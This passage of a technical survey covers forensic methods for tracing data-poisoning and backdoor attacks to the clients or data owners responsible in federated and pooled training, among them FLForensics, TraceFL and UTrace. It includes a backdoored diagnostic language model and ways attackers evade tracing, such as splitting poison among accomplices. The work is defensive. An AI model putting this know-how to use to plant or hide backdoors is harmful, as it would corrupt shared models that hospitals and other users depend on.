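The label $y$ is still the target label. The non-target input can be pure noise, such as an image with random pixel values, so the server needs no real data. The clinic pushes even a noise image towards "clear", so its $s'$ is high too. The malicious hospital taught the model to answer "clear" when it sees a white square, which the noise image lacks, so its $s'$ is low. It may still be a little above zero, because the poisoned copies are also labelled "clear" and raise the bias slightly. Most other honest clients have low values of both scores.

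### Grouping the clients and choosing whom to accuse

Each client is now a point with two coordinates, $(s_i, s'_i)$. FLForensics groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing the number of groups in advance and marks isolated points as outliers. The two scores can have very different ranges, so Jia and colleagues divide each one by the difference between its highest and lowest values before measuring distances. In one of their experiments, malicious clients ended up in the same clusters as honest ones without this step.

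The server then keeps only the clusters whose average $s$ is positive. For each one, it divides the sum of $s'$ by the sum of $s$. A low ratio means the clients pushed the target input towards the target label much more than they pushed an unrelated input. The server accuses every cluster whose ratio is at or below a threshold, which is the same ratio calculated over all the remaining clusters together.

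Suppose four of the ten hospitals are malicious, two are honest screening clinics and four are other honest hospitals, with these scores:

| Hospitals | $s$ | $s'$ | Ratio $s'/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four malicious | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Two screening clinics | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Four others | −1 | −1 | not used |

The positive clusters have a total $s$ of 4 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 42 and a total $s'$ of 4 × 1 + 2 × 6 = 16, so the threshold is 16/42, or 0.38. The malicious hospitals, at 0.125, are below it, while the clinics, at 1.2, are well above it, so the server clears the clinics. With $s$ alone, the server would have accused all six. The example assumes the clusters have already been found. Jia and colleagues set HDBSCAN to ignore any group of fewer than seven clients in their experiments, and ten hospitals would need a smaller minimum.

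The published algorithm tests the outliers one by one in a similar way, but it accuses an outlier whenever $s'_i/s_i$ is at or below the threshold, without checking that $s_i$ is positive. An honest hospital at (−1, 2) pushes the target scan away from "clear", which should count in its favor. But its ratio is −2, so the algorithm would accuse it if HDBSCAN left it out of every cluster. Either this rarely happened in the experiments or the code used for them has a check that the published version lacks. Anyone who implements the method should exclude outliers with $s_i \le 0$.

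### When nobody is guilty

The threshold depends on the same clusters that it judges. Write $S_j$ for the total $s$ of positive cluster *j*, $S'_j$ for its total $s'$, and $r_j = S'_j / S_j$ for its ratio. Then

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\sum_j S'_j}{\sum_j S_j} = \sum_j \frac{S_j}{\sum_k S_k}\, r_j$$

This is a weighted mean of the ratios, with positive weights. In the example it is (32/42) × 0.125 + (10/42) × 1.2 = 0.38. The lowest ratio is never above this mean, so FLForensics accuses at least one positive cluster whenever any exist.

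Suppose nobody poisoned the model and it made an ordinary mistake on a borderline scan. The two clinics are still at (5, 6), and the other eight hospitals are at (−1, −1). The clinics form the only positive cluster, so the threshold is their own ratio, 1.2. Because they meet it exactly, the server flags both as malicious.

The same arithmetic can clear a malicious client. If the positive clusters have different ratios, the highest is above the mean, so the server always clears at least one cluster. Suppose two malicious hospitals are at (8, 1) and two more, using a slightly different trigger or different data, are at (8, 2), with no clinics involved. The threshold is 6/32, or about 0.19, so the server flags the pair at 0.125 and clears the pair at 0.25.

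Before accusing any client, Jia and colleagues check whether the mistake came from an attack. If every positive cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the pushes on the target input and on the noise image are of similar size, and the server concludes that the mistake is an ordinary one. The investigation therefore stops in the example without an attack, where the clinics' ratio is 1.2, and continues in the example with four malicious hospitals, where the ratio is 0.125. As mentioned earlier, this check correctly classified 96% of target inputs and 98% of ordinary errors.

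An investigator should always run this check first, because the accusation step always returns a suspect. Even with the check, one in 50 ordinary errors would have led to an accusation. That is 20 times the 0.1% rate at which Rose and colleagues set their threshold, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because theirs counts innocent owners rather than errors.

This check is also why FLForensics fails against untargeted attacks. These attacks make the model worse on all kinds of inputs, so the misclassified input is no different from the non-target input, and comparing them gives no useful information.

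### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues support the method with three theorems, which depend on their formal definition of a poisoning attack. The definition covers every check point *t*, every malicious client *i* and every honest client *j*:

$$\ell(x, y; w_t + g_t^{(i)}) \le \ell(x, y; w_t + g_t^{(j)}), \qquad \ell(x', y; w_t + g_t^{(i)}) \ge \ell(x', y; w_t + g_t^{(j)})$$

In words, the malicious client's update always lowers the loss on the target input at least as much as any honest client's update does, and never lowers the loss on the non-target input more than an honest client's does.

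Theorem 1 states that a malicious client's $s$ is at least as high as that of an honest client with few examples of the target label. The proof assumes that the loss is exactly linear near $w_t$, i.e. $\ell(w_t + g) = \ell(w_t) + \nabla\ell^\top g$. The left inequality in the definition then becomes $\nabla \ell^\top g_t^{(i)} \le \nabla \ell^\top g_t^{(j)}$, and multiplying by $-\alpha_t$ and summing over the checkpoints gives $s_i \ge s_j$. Theorem 3 applies the same argument to both inequalities to get $s'_i - s_i \le s'_j - s_j$. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 3 therefore sum an ordering that the definition already assumes in every round, and they don't show that real attacks follow this ordering. Theorem 2, which states that label-rich honest clients score at least as high on $s$ as other honest clients, rests on a similar assumption about those clients.

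The definition also makes no exception for label-rich clients, so it implies that every malicious client scores at least as high on $s$ as every honest one. If that were true in practice, ranking clients by $s$ alone would put the malicious ones first, and the second score would only help to set the cutoff.

The theorems also assume a real non-target input with the target label and use the raw updates, whereas the experiments use noise as the input and rescale the updates. Rescaling can change which client scores higher. Suppose a malicious update of length 1 has a product of −0.5 with the gradient, and an honest update of length 0.5 has a product of −0.4. With the raw updates, the malicious client scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. Rescaling both updates to length 1 gives the honest client the higher score, 0.8 to 0.5. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice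 and rely on the experiments to show that the method works anyway.

The algorithm compares ratios, while Theorem 3 is about differences. Corollary 1 is supposed to connect the two by stating that if $s_i$ and $s_j$ are both positive, then $s'_i / s_i \le s'_j / s_j$. This isn't true in general. For example, a malicious client with $(s, s') = (2, −1)$ has a higher $s$ and a lower $s'$ than an honest client with $(1, −0.9)$, as the theory requires, and both values of $s$ are positive. But the malicious client's ratio is −0.5 and the honest client's is −0.9, so the honest client looks guiltier.

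The error is in the first step of the proof, which replaces the denominator $s_i$ with the smaller $s_j$. This makes a positive fraction larger but a negative one smaller. The corollary does hold if the honest client's $s'$ is zero or more. The text of the definition seems to guarantee this, because according to it an honest update doesn't increase the loss on the non-target input. But according to the same passage, an honest update doesn't lower the loss on the target input. Every honest $s$ would then be zero or negative, and the corollary, which needs a positive $s_j$, would apply to no honest client.

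### Accuracy on five datasets

In the main experiment, as in the tests of training-time defences, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, except on ImageNet-Fruits, where 8 of 40 were. Every client took part in every round, and the server averaged the updates and stored those from every tenth round. The attacks were Scaling, ALIE and Edge, the attack that uses mislabelled rare images such as the unripe bananas.

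Jia and colleagues compared FLForensics with a one-score variant that accuses every cluster with a positive average $s$. They also adapted Poison Forensics, a 2022 method for finding poisoned examples in centrally stored data, and let it read the clients' training data, which a real server could not do. The table converts their error rates into numbers of clients. Each cell gives the number of honest clients the method accused, followed by the number of malicious clients it missed.

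| Dataset | Attack | FLForensics | One score only | Poison Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| | ALIE | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| | Edge | 0 / 2 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| | ALIE | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| | Edge | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST | Scaling | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| | ALIE | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 26 / 0 |
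| | Edge | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 | Scaling | 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| | ALIE | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 22 / 2 |
| | Edge | 3 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | Scaling | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 12 / 4 |
| | ALIE | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | Edge | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 0 |

Across all 15 tests, FLForensics flagged 6 of 1,056 honest clients as malicious and missed 3 of 264 malicious ones. The one-score variant flagged 106 honest clients, so the second score removes almost all of the false positives. On CIFAR-10 with the Scaling attack, the variant flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients, the same as the number of clients to whom the experimenters gave extra examples of the target label.

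These results are excellent, but each cell in the table probably comes from a single trial, because Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified target input at random for each dataset and every error rate corresponds to a whole number of clients. The table therefore shows that the method can separate malicious from benign clients very well, but not how often it would fail with a different starting input or training run. The attackers also poisoned every round, which made them easy to trace. ImageNet-Fruits had only eight malicious clients, close to the minimum cluster size of seven, so Jia and colleagues entered each client's scores twice before clustering.

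The method still worked when the true share of attackers was not a fifth. On CIFAR-10 with the Scaling attack, it accused no honest client when the malicious share was 10%, 30% or 40%, and at 40% it missed 2 of the 40 malicious clients. Replacing the noise with a real image or tweet made little difference. The largest change was on Sentiment140, where false accusations fell from 2 to 1 under Scaling and from 3 to 1 under Edge.

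An investigator is likely to need FLForensics after a defence has let an attack through, so Jia and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 models trained with the defences described earlier. With Trim, Median and FLTrust, it flagged no honest clients under any of the three attacks and missed only 2 of the 20 malicious clients, under Edge. With FLAME, it wrongly flagged 3 honest clients under Scaling and 8 under Edge. Jia and colleagues think the Scaling errors occurred because FLAME weakened the attack, and the flagged clients were label-rich. If so, a defence that partly works makes an investigator more likely to blame an innocent client.

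### What it costs to keep the updates

The scores need little computation. Each checkpoint takes two gradient calculations, one for the target input and one for the non-target input, and each stored update takes two dot products. The CIFAR-10 experiment needs 300 gradients and 30,000 dot products, while leaving out each client once would take 150,000 rounds of training.

Storage is the main overhead. The CIFAR-10 experiment kept 150 check points for each of 100 clients, or 15,000 updates, of a ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The model has about 270,000 parameters, so each update takes up about a megabyte and the whole record took 15 GB. The server can store less, since the results were still perfect with 50 check points. With 10, FLForensics caught all 20 malicious clients but also accused 3 honest ones.

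If the server samples only some clients each round, each client appears in fewer check points. In tests where 10% of the clients took part in each round, FLForensics made no errors, but the server had stored updates from all 1,500 rounds. At ten clients a round, that is 15,000 updates, the same number as before.

Jia and colleagues also report 22 GB for ImageNet-Fruits, with 100 checkpoints and 40 clients, which seems too low. They say the model is a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 has more than 23 million parameters, so 4,000 updates at four bytes per parameter would need nearly 400 GB. They may have used a smaller version or compressed the updates.

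The record grows in proportion to the model's size. Suppose ten companies train a language model with 7 billion parameters and store each parameter in two bytes. Each update is 14 GB, so 100 check points for ten clients come to 1,000 updates, or 14 TB, plus 1.4 TB for the shared models. A few hard disks would hold this, and a company that can train such a model can afford them. The record needs much less storage if the clients train only a small add-on to a fixed model, a common way to fine-tune language models. With an add-on of 20 million parameters, the same 1,000 updates would take 40 GB.

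The privacy risk of storing client updates may matter more than the disk space they take up, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a client's private training examples from its updates. Jia and colleagues argue that the stored record adds no risk if the server stays secure, and none if an intruder was there from the start, because that intruder could copy the updates as they arrived. The danger comes from someone who breaks in after training and finds a history of what every client sent, rather than only the final model.

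The clients therefore have to decide before training how long the server may keep the updates. A short period limits the damage from a break-in, but a backdoor can go unnoticed for months. A partial solution is to encrypt the updates and split the key among several clients, so that the server can decrypt them only if those clients agree to an investigation. FLForensics does not include this step.

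FLForensics cannot be used with secure aggregation, because the server sees only sums of the clients' updates. *FedAttr* (2026) suggests that individual clients may sometimes still be identifiable, though it addresses copyright, not poisoning. When several institutions fine-tune a language model together, FedAttr identifies which of them used documents that carry a hidden statistical watermark. It estimates each client's update from the sums, scores the estimates for traces of the watermark, and combines the evidence over several rounds. Within five rounds, it found every client that had used the documents and flagged no others, while adding 6.3% to the training time. It is unlikely to be as accurate for poisoning, because a watermark is a known signal that the document owner designed to be detectable, whereas an attacker designs a backdoor to be hard to see. The result also means that secure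 aggregation gives clients less privacy than they might expect.

### Debugging tools that look for faulty clients

Software engineers have treated the problem as debugging. They assume that a client is faulty, perhaps because its staff labelled the data badly, and look for the source of the fault.

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) starts from the models that clients sent in one round and needs no target input or real data. It generates random images and keeps about ten on which at least five clients' models agree on a label. It runs each image through every client's model and records which neurons, the model's internal units, are active. It then leaves out each client in turn and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. FedDebug reports the client whose absence gives the highest count as faulty. To find several faulty clients, it removes that client and repeats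 the search.

When one client's labels were all wrong, FedDebug identified that client every time, whether there were 10, 30 or 50 clients in total. With two to seven faulty clients, its accuracy averaged 90.3% but differed widely between two network designs. Among 50 clients, accuracy was 96% to 100% with a DenseNet-121 and only 50% to 80% with a ResNet-50. Accuracy also fell when the fault was milder. With 40% of the labels wrong, it was about 58% for DenseNet and 88% for ResNet.

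These tests differ greatly from the case of a poisoned model. Having every label wrong makes a client's whole model abnormal, while a backdoor is meant to leave behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. Random images are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. In the tests with non-IID data, clients had different amounts of data, but no client's data was concentrated in one label. FedDebug also always identifies some client as faulty, because leaving out one client will always give the highest count.

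The same researchers later built *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), a tool that starts from a single prediction. Under FedAvg, each weight of the shared model is an average of the clients' weights, so the input to any neuron splits exactly into one part per client. TraceFL multiplies each part by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that neuron's output, which measures how much the neuron matters for this prediction. It then adds up each client's results over all neurons, counting later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1. It attributes the prediction to the client with the largest share.

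Suppose two hospitals with equal amounts of data have weights of (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) for a neuron that receives the inputs (1, 2). The first hospital's part is half of 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.3, and the second's is half of 0.2 + 1.0, or 0.6. If the gradient for this neuron is 2, the first hospital's total rises by 0.6 and the second's by 1.2.

In the test on wrong predictions, Gill and colleagues changed one label to another throughout the data of one of ten clients. TraceFL found that client in every image test and in 94% to 100% of text tests. FedDebug averaged 32% on the same image tests. At the strongest label skew, a Dirichlet α of 0.3, its average was 8.5%, slightly worse than picking a client at random. So FedDebug's 100% in its own tests depended on the kind of fault and on how the labels were distributed across clients.

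Gill and colleagues also report about 99% accuracy on correct predictions, but this result is weaker than it sounds because they count a client as responsible if its training data includes the predicted label. Many clients hold at least a few examples of most labels even when the data are skewed, so a randomly chosen client would often meet this definition too. The definition would also mislead an investigator, because it makes the honest screening clinic "responsible" for the answer "clear".

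TraceFL examines only the clients that took part in the round that produced the model. If hospital G poisoned the model and left before the final round, the other clients started that round from weights that were already poisoned, and TraceFL divides responsibility for the poison among them. FLForensics avoids this by adding up scores over all of training. TraceFL also ranks the clients without testing whether the top one is guilty, and its shares add up to 1 even if every client is honest. However, it needs the clients' models from only one round and is fast, taking 3.7 seconds on average.

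TraceFL also came out before FLForensics, so the claim by Jia and colleagues to have built the first method for tracing malicious clients needs qualifying. *FLTracer* (2023), from the same year as TraceFL, claims to be the first to trace poisoning attacks in federated learning. FLForensics is better described as the first to combine a misclassified target input with the record of many rounds to decide which clients to accuse.

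### Later work

Newer work mostly studies language models, whose wrong answers are sequences of words rather than single labels. *ProToken* (2026) calculates each client's contribution to every token, a word or piece of a word, that the shared model produces. In its main example, several hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and one of them has a backdoor that makes the model start a reply with "I'm sorry, but" when a doctor asks about treatment. The clients contribute almost equally to "I'm" because they all started from the same pre-trained model. The backdoored hospital contributes slightly more than the others to "sorry" and "but". No single token is enough to identify it, but the small differences add up to a clear one over the whole reply.

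This demonstration has a known culprit and doesn't include an honest hospital that often writes "I'm sorry, but" in its own records. Such a hospital would be the equivalent of the label-rich client, and it would also stand out once its small differences were added up. FLForensics' second score might help. The investigator could compare each hospital's contribution to the suspicious reply with its contribution to the same words given in answer to an unrelated question.

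No later method has clearly replaced FLForensics for classifiers. In its July 2026 review of the field, *Beware What You Autocomplete* still cited the methods of Jia and colleagues and of Rose and colleagues as its examples of tracing malicious clients in federated learning.

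## Scoring each party from its individual training examples

In pooled training, the servers can estimate how much each training example contributed to a wrong answer and then combine each owner's estimates. This approach developed from methods for finding poisoned examples.

### Clearing examples in clusters

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) find poisoned training examples by ruling out the harmless ones in groups. They cluster the examples by their gradients, so that examples that push the model in similar directions end up together, and make the model approximately unlearn one cluster. If the model still gives the wrong answer on the target input, that cluster wasn't needed for the attack, and they rule out its examples. They then cluster the remaining examples again and stop when they can rule out no more. In their own experiments, more than 98% of the examples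 they marked as poisoned really were, and they found almost 97% of all the poisoned ones.

Jia and colleagues' adapted version could read every client's training data. It accused a client if the share of that client's examples marked as poisoned was higher than the share among all clients' examples. On CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack, this rule produced the ten false accusations mentioned earlier, which amount to 12.5% of the honest clients. Across all 15 combinations of dataset and attack, it accused 146 of 1,056 honest clients and missed 6 of 264 malicious ones.

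The method's errors on the ten honest clients were large. In the Scaling attack, each malicious client copies all its training images and poisons the copies, so about a sixth of all images were poisoned. Assuming the method found all of them, the rule would accuse an honest client only if the method wrongly marked more than a sixth of that client's images. The likely cause is the many clean examples with the target label, which also caused errors in the one-score version of FLForensics.

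Jia and colleagues saw the same error in a test without clients. They took 20,431 CIFAR-10 images with very uneven class sizes, added a trigger to 10% of them and chose a common class as the target label. Poison Forensics found every poisoned image but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. FLForensics, with each image treated as a client, flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones.

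Poison Forensics is also a poor fit for MPC. The servers must not learn which examples the method has cleared, so they have to reprocess the whole dataset in every round of clustering. They can't do this work in advance either, because it depends on the target input.

### Comparing gradients by direction

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, score each example directly, with no clustering or unlearning. They start from TracInCP, an earlier method that multiplies an example's gradient by the target input's gradient at each check point and adds up the products. Their change is to divide each gradient by its length, which gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

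$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \frac{g_t(z)^\top g_t(\hat z)}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(\hat z)\|}$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\hat z$ is the target input with its wrong label, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at checkpoint $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

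Dividing by the gradients' lengths matters because a model learns a backdoor quickly and then classifies the poisoned examples very confidently, so their loss and gradients are tiny. Suppose the target input's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), a poisoned scan's is (0.003, 0.004), and an honest but difficult scan's is (0.5, −0.1). The dot product with the target's gradient is 0.005 for the poisoned scan and 0.22 for the honest one, so the honest scan looks 44 times as influential. Dividing by the lengths gives cosines of 1 for the poisoned scan and 0.43 for the honest one, so the poisoned scan ranks higher.

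Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this by training a classifier to separate 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, after adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Without the added zeros, the model's answers on new zeros were close to chance. With them, it always answered "airplane", so the 150 images were clearly responsible. None of the existing influence methods consistently put zeros among the five most influential training images, but every method did once Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled its gradients. Of the rescaled methods, GAS did best.

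GAS did much worse when Jia and colleagues used it to identify malicious clients. They again gave the server all the training data and applied the same accusation rule as for Poison Forensics. Across the 15 tests, this version accused 157 of 1,056 honest clients and missed 94 of 264 malicious ones. On MNIST under the Scaling attack, it missed 19 of the 20 malicious clients and accused 33 honest ones.

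These tests are a weak basis for judging GAS itself, because GAS only produces scores. Jia and colleagues had to add a clustering step that looks for outliers to decide which scores count as poisoned. That step may well have caused many of the errors, since GAS combined with it caught all 20 malicious clients on MNIST under the Edge attack. Another way of turning example scores into scores for whole parties might work better.

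### What the servers record during training

UTrace, a system by Rose and colleagues, applies GAS to pooled private training. At each checkpoint, the servers save the model, the learning rate and a compressed gradient for every training example. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50 checkpoints over 30 epochs. The owners can delete their data after training because an investigation needs only the saved gradients.

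The image classifier, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, so storing full gradients for 50,000 images at 50 checkpoints would take around 110 TB at four bytes per number. To save space, Rose and colleagues keep only the gradient of the last layer, which has about 5,000 parameters, and this reduces the total to about 51 GB. It also saves computation, because the servers can calculate a last-layer gradient from the model's prediction without working backwards through the other layers.

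They then compress each gradient with a random projection. The servers multiply the roughly 5,000 numbers by a matrix $G$ with 64 rows of random entries and keep the 64 results. The entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/64, which makes the product of two compressed gradients correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)^\top (Gv)\big] = u^\top v$$

The compressed gradients take up 640 MB, or several times that when stored as secret shares. Compression also adds random error. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the true product is 0, but the estimate at a single check point is typically off by about 0.125. Rose and colleagues draw a new matrix at every check point, so one unlucky draw can't distort the whole score. With their learning rates, the errors partly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.03.

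These learning rates also determine which part of training counts most. On CIFAR-10 the rate starts at 0.01 and falls to a tenth each time after epochs 10, 20 and 25. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the first ten epochs get about 90% of the total weight. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that even spacing may be a poor choice if the model learns the attack very early or very late, but nobody knows during training when the model will learn it.

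Keeping only the last layer could also lose evidence. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that, for two backdoors, the first and last layers together accounted for more than half of the target input's gradient, and which of the two accounted for more depended on the attack. Rose and colleagues report only a slight loss of accuracy from using the last one or two layers.

### Scoring an owner by its most suspicious examples

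In the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. Let $h$ be the list of features that the network computes from an image, $p$ its predicted probabilities and $y$ the label, written as a 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. The gradient is the product of the error $p - y$ and the features $h$, so the cosine between an example's gradient and the target input's splits into two parts:

$$\cos\big(g(z), g(\hat z)\big) = \cos(p - y,\ \hat p - \hat y)\cdot\cos(h, \hat h)$$

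With only two labels, the first part is 1 for every example labelled "clear" and −1 for every example labelled "nodule". The score of a "clear" scan then depends on how closely its features match those of the misclassified scan. Poisoned copies match well because they carry the same white square.

The servers now have a score for every example and need one for each owner. Averaging an owner's scores hides a small amount of poison. Suppose each hospital has 5,000 scans, and ordinary scans score 0.2 on average if they are "clear" and −0.2 if they are "nodule". Half of hospital G's scans are "clear", and 5 of its scans (0.1%) are poisoned and score 0.9. The poison raises G's average by only about 0.0009. An innocent hospital with 51% "clear" scans has an average of 0.004, more than four times as much, so ranking the hospitals by average would mainly sort them by their mix of diagnoses.

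UTrace instead uses the mean of each owner's *k* highest scores, with $k = 32$ for CIFAR-10:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(\text{the } j\text{-th highest score among owner } i\text{'s examples}\big)$$

Suppose the 32 most similar clean scans at any hospital each score 0.5. An innocent hospital scores 0.5, while G scores (5 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.5)/32, or 0.56. This gap of 0.06 is about 70 times what the poison added to the average. With $k = 1$ the gap would be larger, 0.9 against 0.5, but one unusual honest scan could then incriminate an innocent hospital.

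The CIFAR-10 experiments did not test a poisoning rate as low as 0.1%. In each attack, Rose and colleagues split 500 to 2,500 poisoned images among the malicious owners. Even with 500 images and four malicious owners, each had about 125 poisoned images among roughly 5,000, or 2.5%. The case for the top-*k* score at 0.1% therefore depends on the argument above.

The best *k* also depends on the attack, which an investigator doesn't know when choosing *k*. With a standard backdoor and four malicious owners, the TPR was close to 100% at $k = 32$ but below 40% at $k = 64$. For an attack on a subpopulation, a group of similar images that the attacker wants misclassified, $k = 256$ worked best. Rose and colleagues explain that too large a *k* lets clean examples dominate the score. This can't fully explain the backdoor result, because each malicious owner had about 625 poisoned images, many more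 than 64. Perhaps only some of the poisoned images closely resemble any one target input.

### Copies of the poison

Accomplices can defeat leave-one-party-out retraining but not gradient similarity. An example's score depends only on that example, the target input and the saved models, so if hospitals G and H hold identical poisoned scans, both scans get the same high score. Extra copies make the saved models learn the backdoor faster, but the gradients keep roughly the same direction, and GAS doesn't depend on their length.

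Dividing the poisoned examples among several parties, unlike copying them to each party, lowers each party's score. Suppose the attack needs 40 poisoned scans. If G holds all of them, its 32 highest scores are all 0.9. If four hospitals hold ten each, each one scores (10 × 0.9 + 22 × 0.5)/32, or 0.63, which is much closer to an innocent hospital's 0.5. Dividing the examples helps the attacker more when the attack needs few of them.

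### Results on images

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with unlearning, the approach behind Camel, on four attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten owners, whose mixes of labels were nearly identical. BadNets, a standard backdoor attack, uses 2,500 images with wrong labels. The subpopulation attack mislabels 1,000 images similar to the targets. The two clean-label attacks, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, slightly alter 500 images but leave their labels correct. Witches' Brew targets one particular test image, while Sleeper Agent installs a backdoor.

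The table shows the results with one and with four malicious owners. Both methods use thresholds meant to keep the FPR at 0.1%.

| Attack | Malicious owners | mAP, UTrace | mAP, unlearning | TPR, UTrace | TPR, unlearning | FPR, UTrace | FPR, unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.02% | 2.47% |
| | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.23% |
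| Subpopulation | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 72.2% | 92.1% | 0% | 0.09% |
| | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 24.0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 35.3% | 79.4% | 0.10% | 0% |
| | 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |

On BadNets, unlearning and UTrace both ranked the culprits perfectly. Unlearning also flagged every culprit, but when there was only one, its false positive rate was almost 25 times the intended rate. Rose and colleagues attribute this to the model's extremely low loss on backdoored images, which can change by several orders of magnitude when an innocent owner's data is unlearned. A threshold that is safe for ordinary errors is therefore too low. UTrace's scores don't depend on the size of the gradients, and its threshold was much more reliable.

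Rose and colleagues summarize their results as UTrace beating unlearning on every attack except Sleeper Agent. With only one malicious owner, however, unlearning also did better on the subpopulation attack, and UTrace overtook it there only as the number of malicious owners grew. This is what one would expect if additional malicious owners hurt unlearning more than they hurt gradient similarity.

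Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST. Against BadNets, UTrace caught 91% of culprits when there was one and 75% when there were four. Unlearning caught at least 99.6% in both cases, but again made too many false accusations when there was one culprit. When the attacker only changed labels, UTrace caught 92% with one culprit and 45% with four, while unlearning caught 58% and under 1%.

### Clean-label attacks

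Clean-label attacks are the hardest to trace, partly because they use little poison and the altered images look like ordinary, correctly labelled ones. UTrace identified a lone culprit in 50% of Witches' Brew trials, but there were few trials. The published rates are consistent with 24 trials, which would mean 12 successes and a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Rose and colleagues suggest that better results may require several misclassified inputs or some knowledge of the type of attack.

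Jia and colleagues got a better result in federated learning, though with an easier setup. They altered cat images so that the model's internal features for them resembled those of dog images, but kept the label "cat". Their method, FLForensics, caught all 20 malicious clients and wrongly accused 5 of the 80 honest ones. They argue that it can work because it examines model updates, which show the effect of the poison even when the labels are correct. The results aren't directly comparable with UTrace's, because the attackers here had many more chances to leave evidence and FLForensics doesn't set its threshold for a fixed FPR.

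### Attacks that defeat unlearning

Rose and colleagues also tested UTrace on the three attacks they designed to defeat unlearning. The table gives UTrace's TPR.

| Attack | 1 culprit | 2 culprits | 3 culprits | 4 culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent labels | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| Tied to ordinary accuracy | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Both combined | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 90.0% |

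The FPR never exceeded 0.15%, which is far better than unlearning's. However, these attacks exploit unlearning's use of the loss. UTrace doesn't use the loss, so they don't test its own weak point, which is the assumption that poisoned examples push the model in the same direction as the target input. Rose and colleagues think an attacker might get around this assumption by changing the network's internal features in a way only indirectly related to the target, but they didn't build such an attack.

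### Results on text and malware

For text, Rose and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their four kinds of trigger were a pair of odd characters, a biblical writing style, a particular sentence structure and a fixed sentence. For malware, they trained a network on features of Windows programs and used two backdoors. One sets randomly selected features to fixed values, and the other chooses features that matter most to the model and keeps the labels correct. The table gives the TPR for one and four culprits.

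| Data | Trigger | UTrace, 1 culprit | UTrace, 4 culprits | Unlearning, 1 culprit | Unlearning, 4 culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Odd characters | 82.8% | 33.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Biblical style | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 4.7% |
| | Sentence structure | 100% | 59.0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| | Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Malware | Random features | 32.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
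| | Important features | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 5.9% |

Neither method accused an innocent owner in any of these tests. On the film reviews, UTrace's large lead over unlearning comes entirely from the threshold. Unlearning ranked every culprit above every innocent owner for all four triggers, with an mAP of 1.0, while UTrace fell slightly short of this on the odd characters. But unlearning's scores didn't reach the threshold that Rose and colleagues had set from clean models. On images, the threshold for the same kind of score was too low against BadNets. Loss-based scores vary too much between attacks for one threshold to suit them all.

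Unlearning would therefore have worked just as well on the film reviews for an investigator who only needed to know whom to examine first. UTrace is more useful when the consortium wants to accuse someone. But setting its threshold requires models trained on clean data, and a consortium that has just found poison in its pool can't be sure any of its data is clean. It could use public data of the same kind, but the threshold might then fit less well. The consortium would also have to pay for the extra training runs.

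The random-feature backdoor on malware was hard for both methods. With one malicious party, UTrace's mAP was 0.97, slightly below unlearning's 0.99, and its TPR was only 33%. Rose and colleagues suggest that a trigger made of important features leaves a stronger signal in the gradients than one made of random features. That would explain why the clean-label backdoor was easier to trace than the wrong-label one on malware, the reverse of what they found on images.

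### What it costs under MPC

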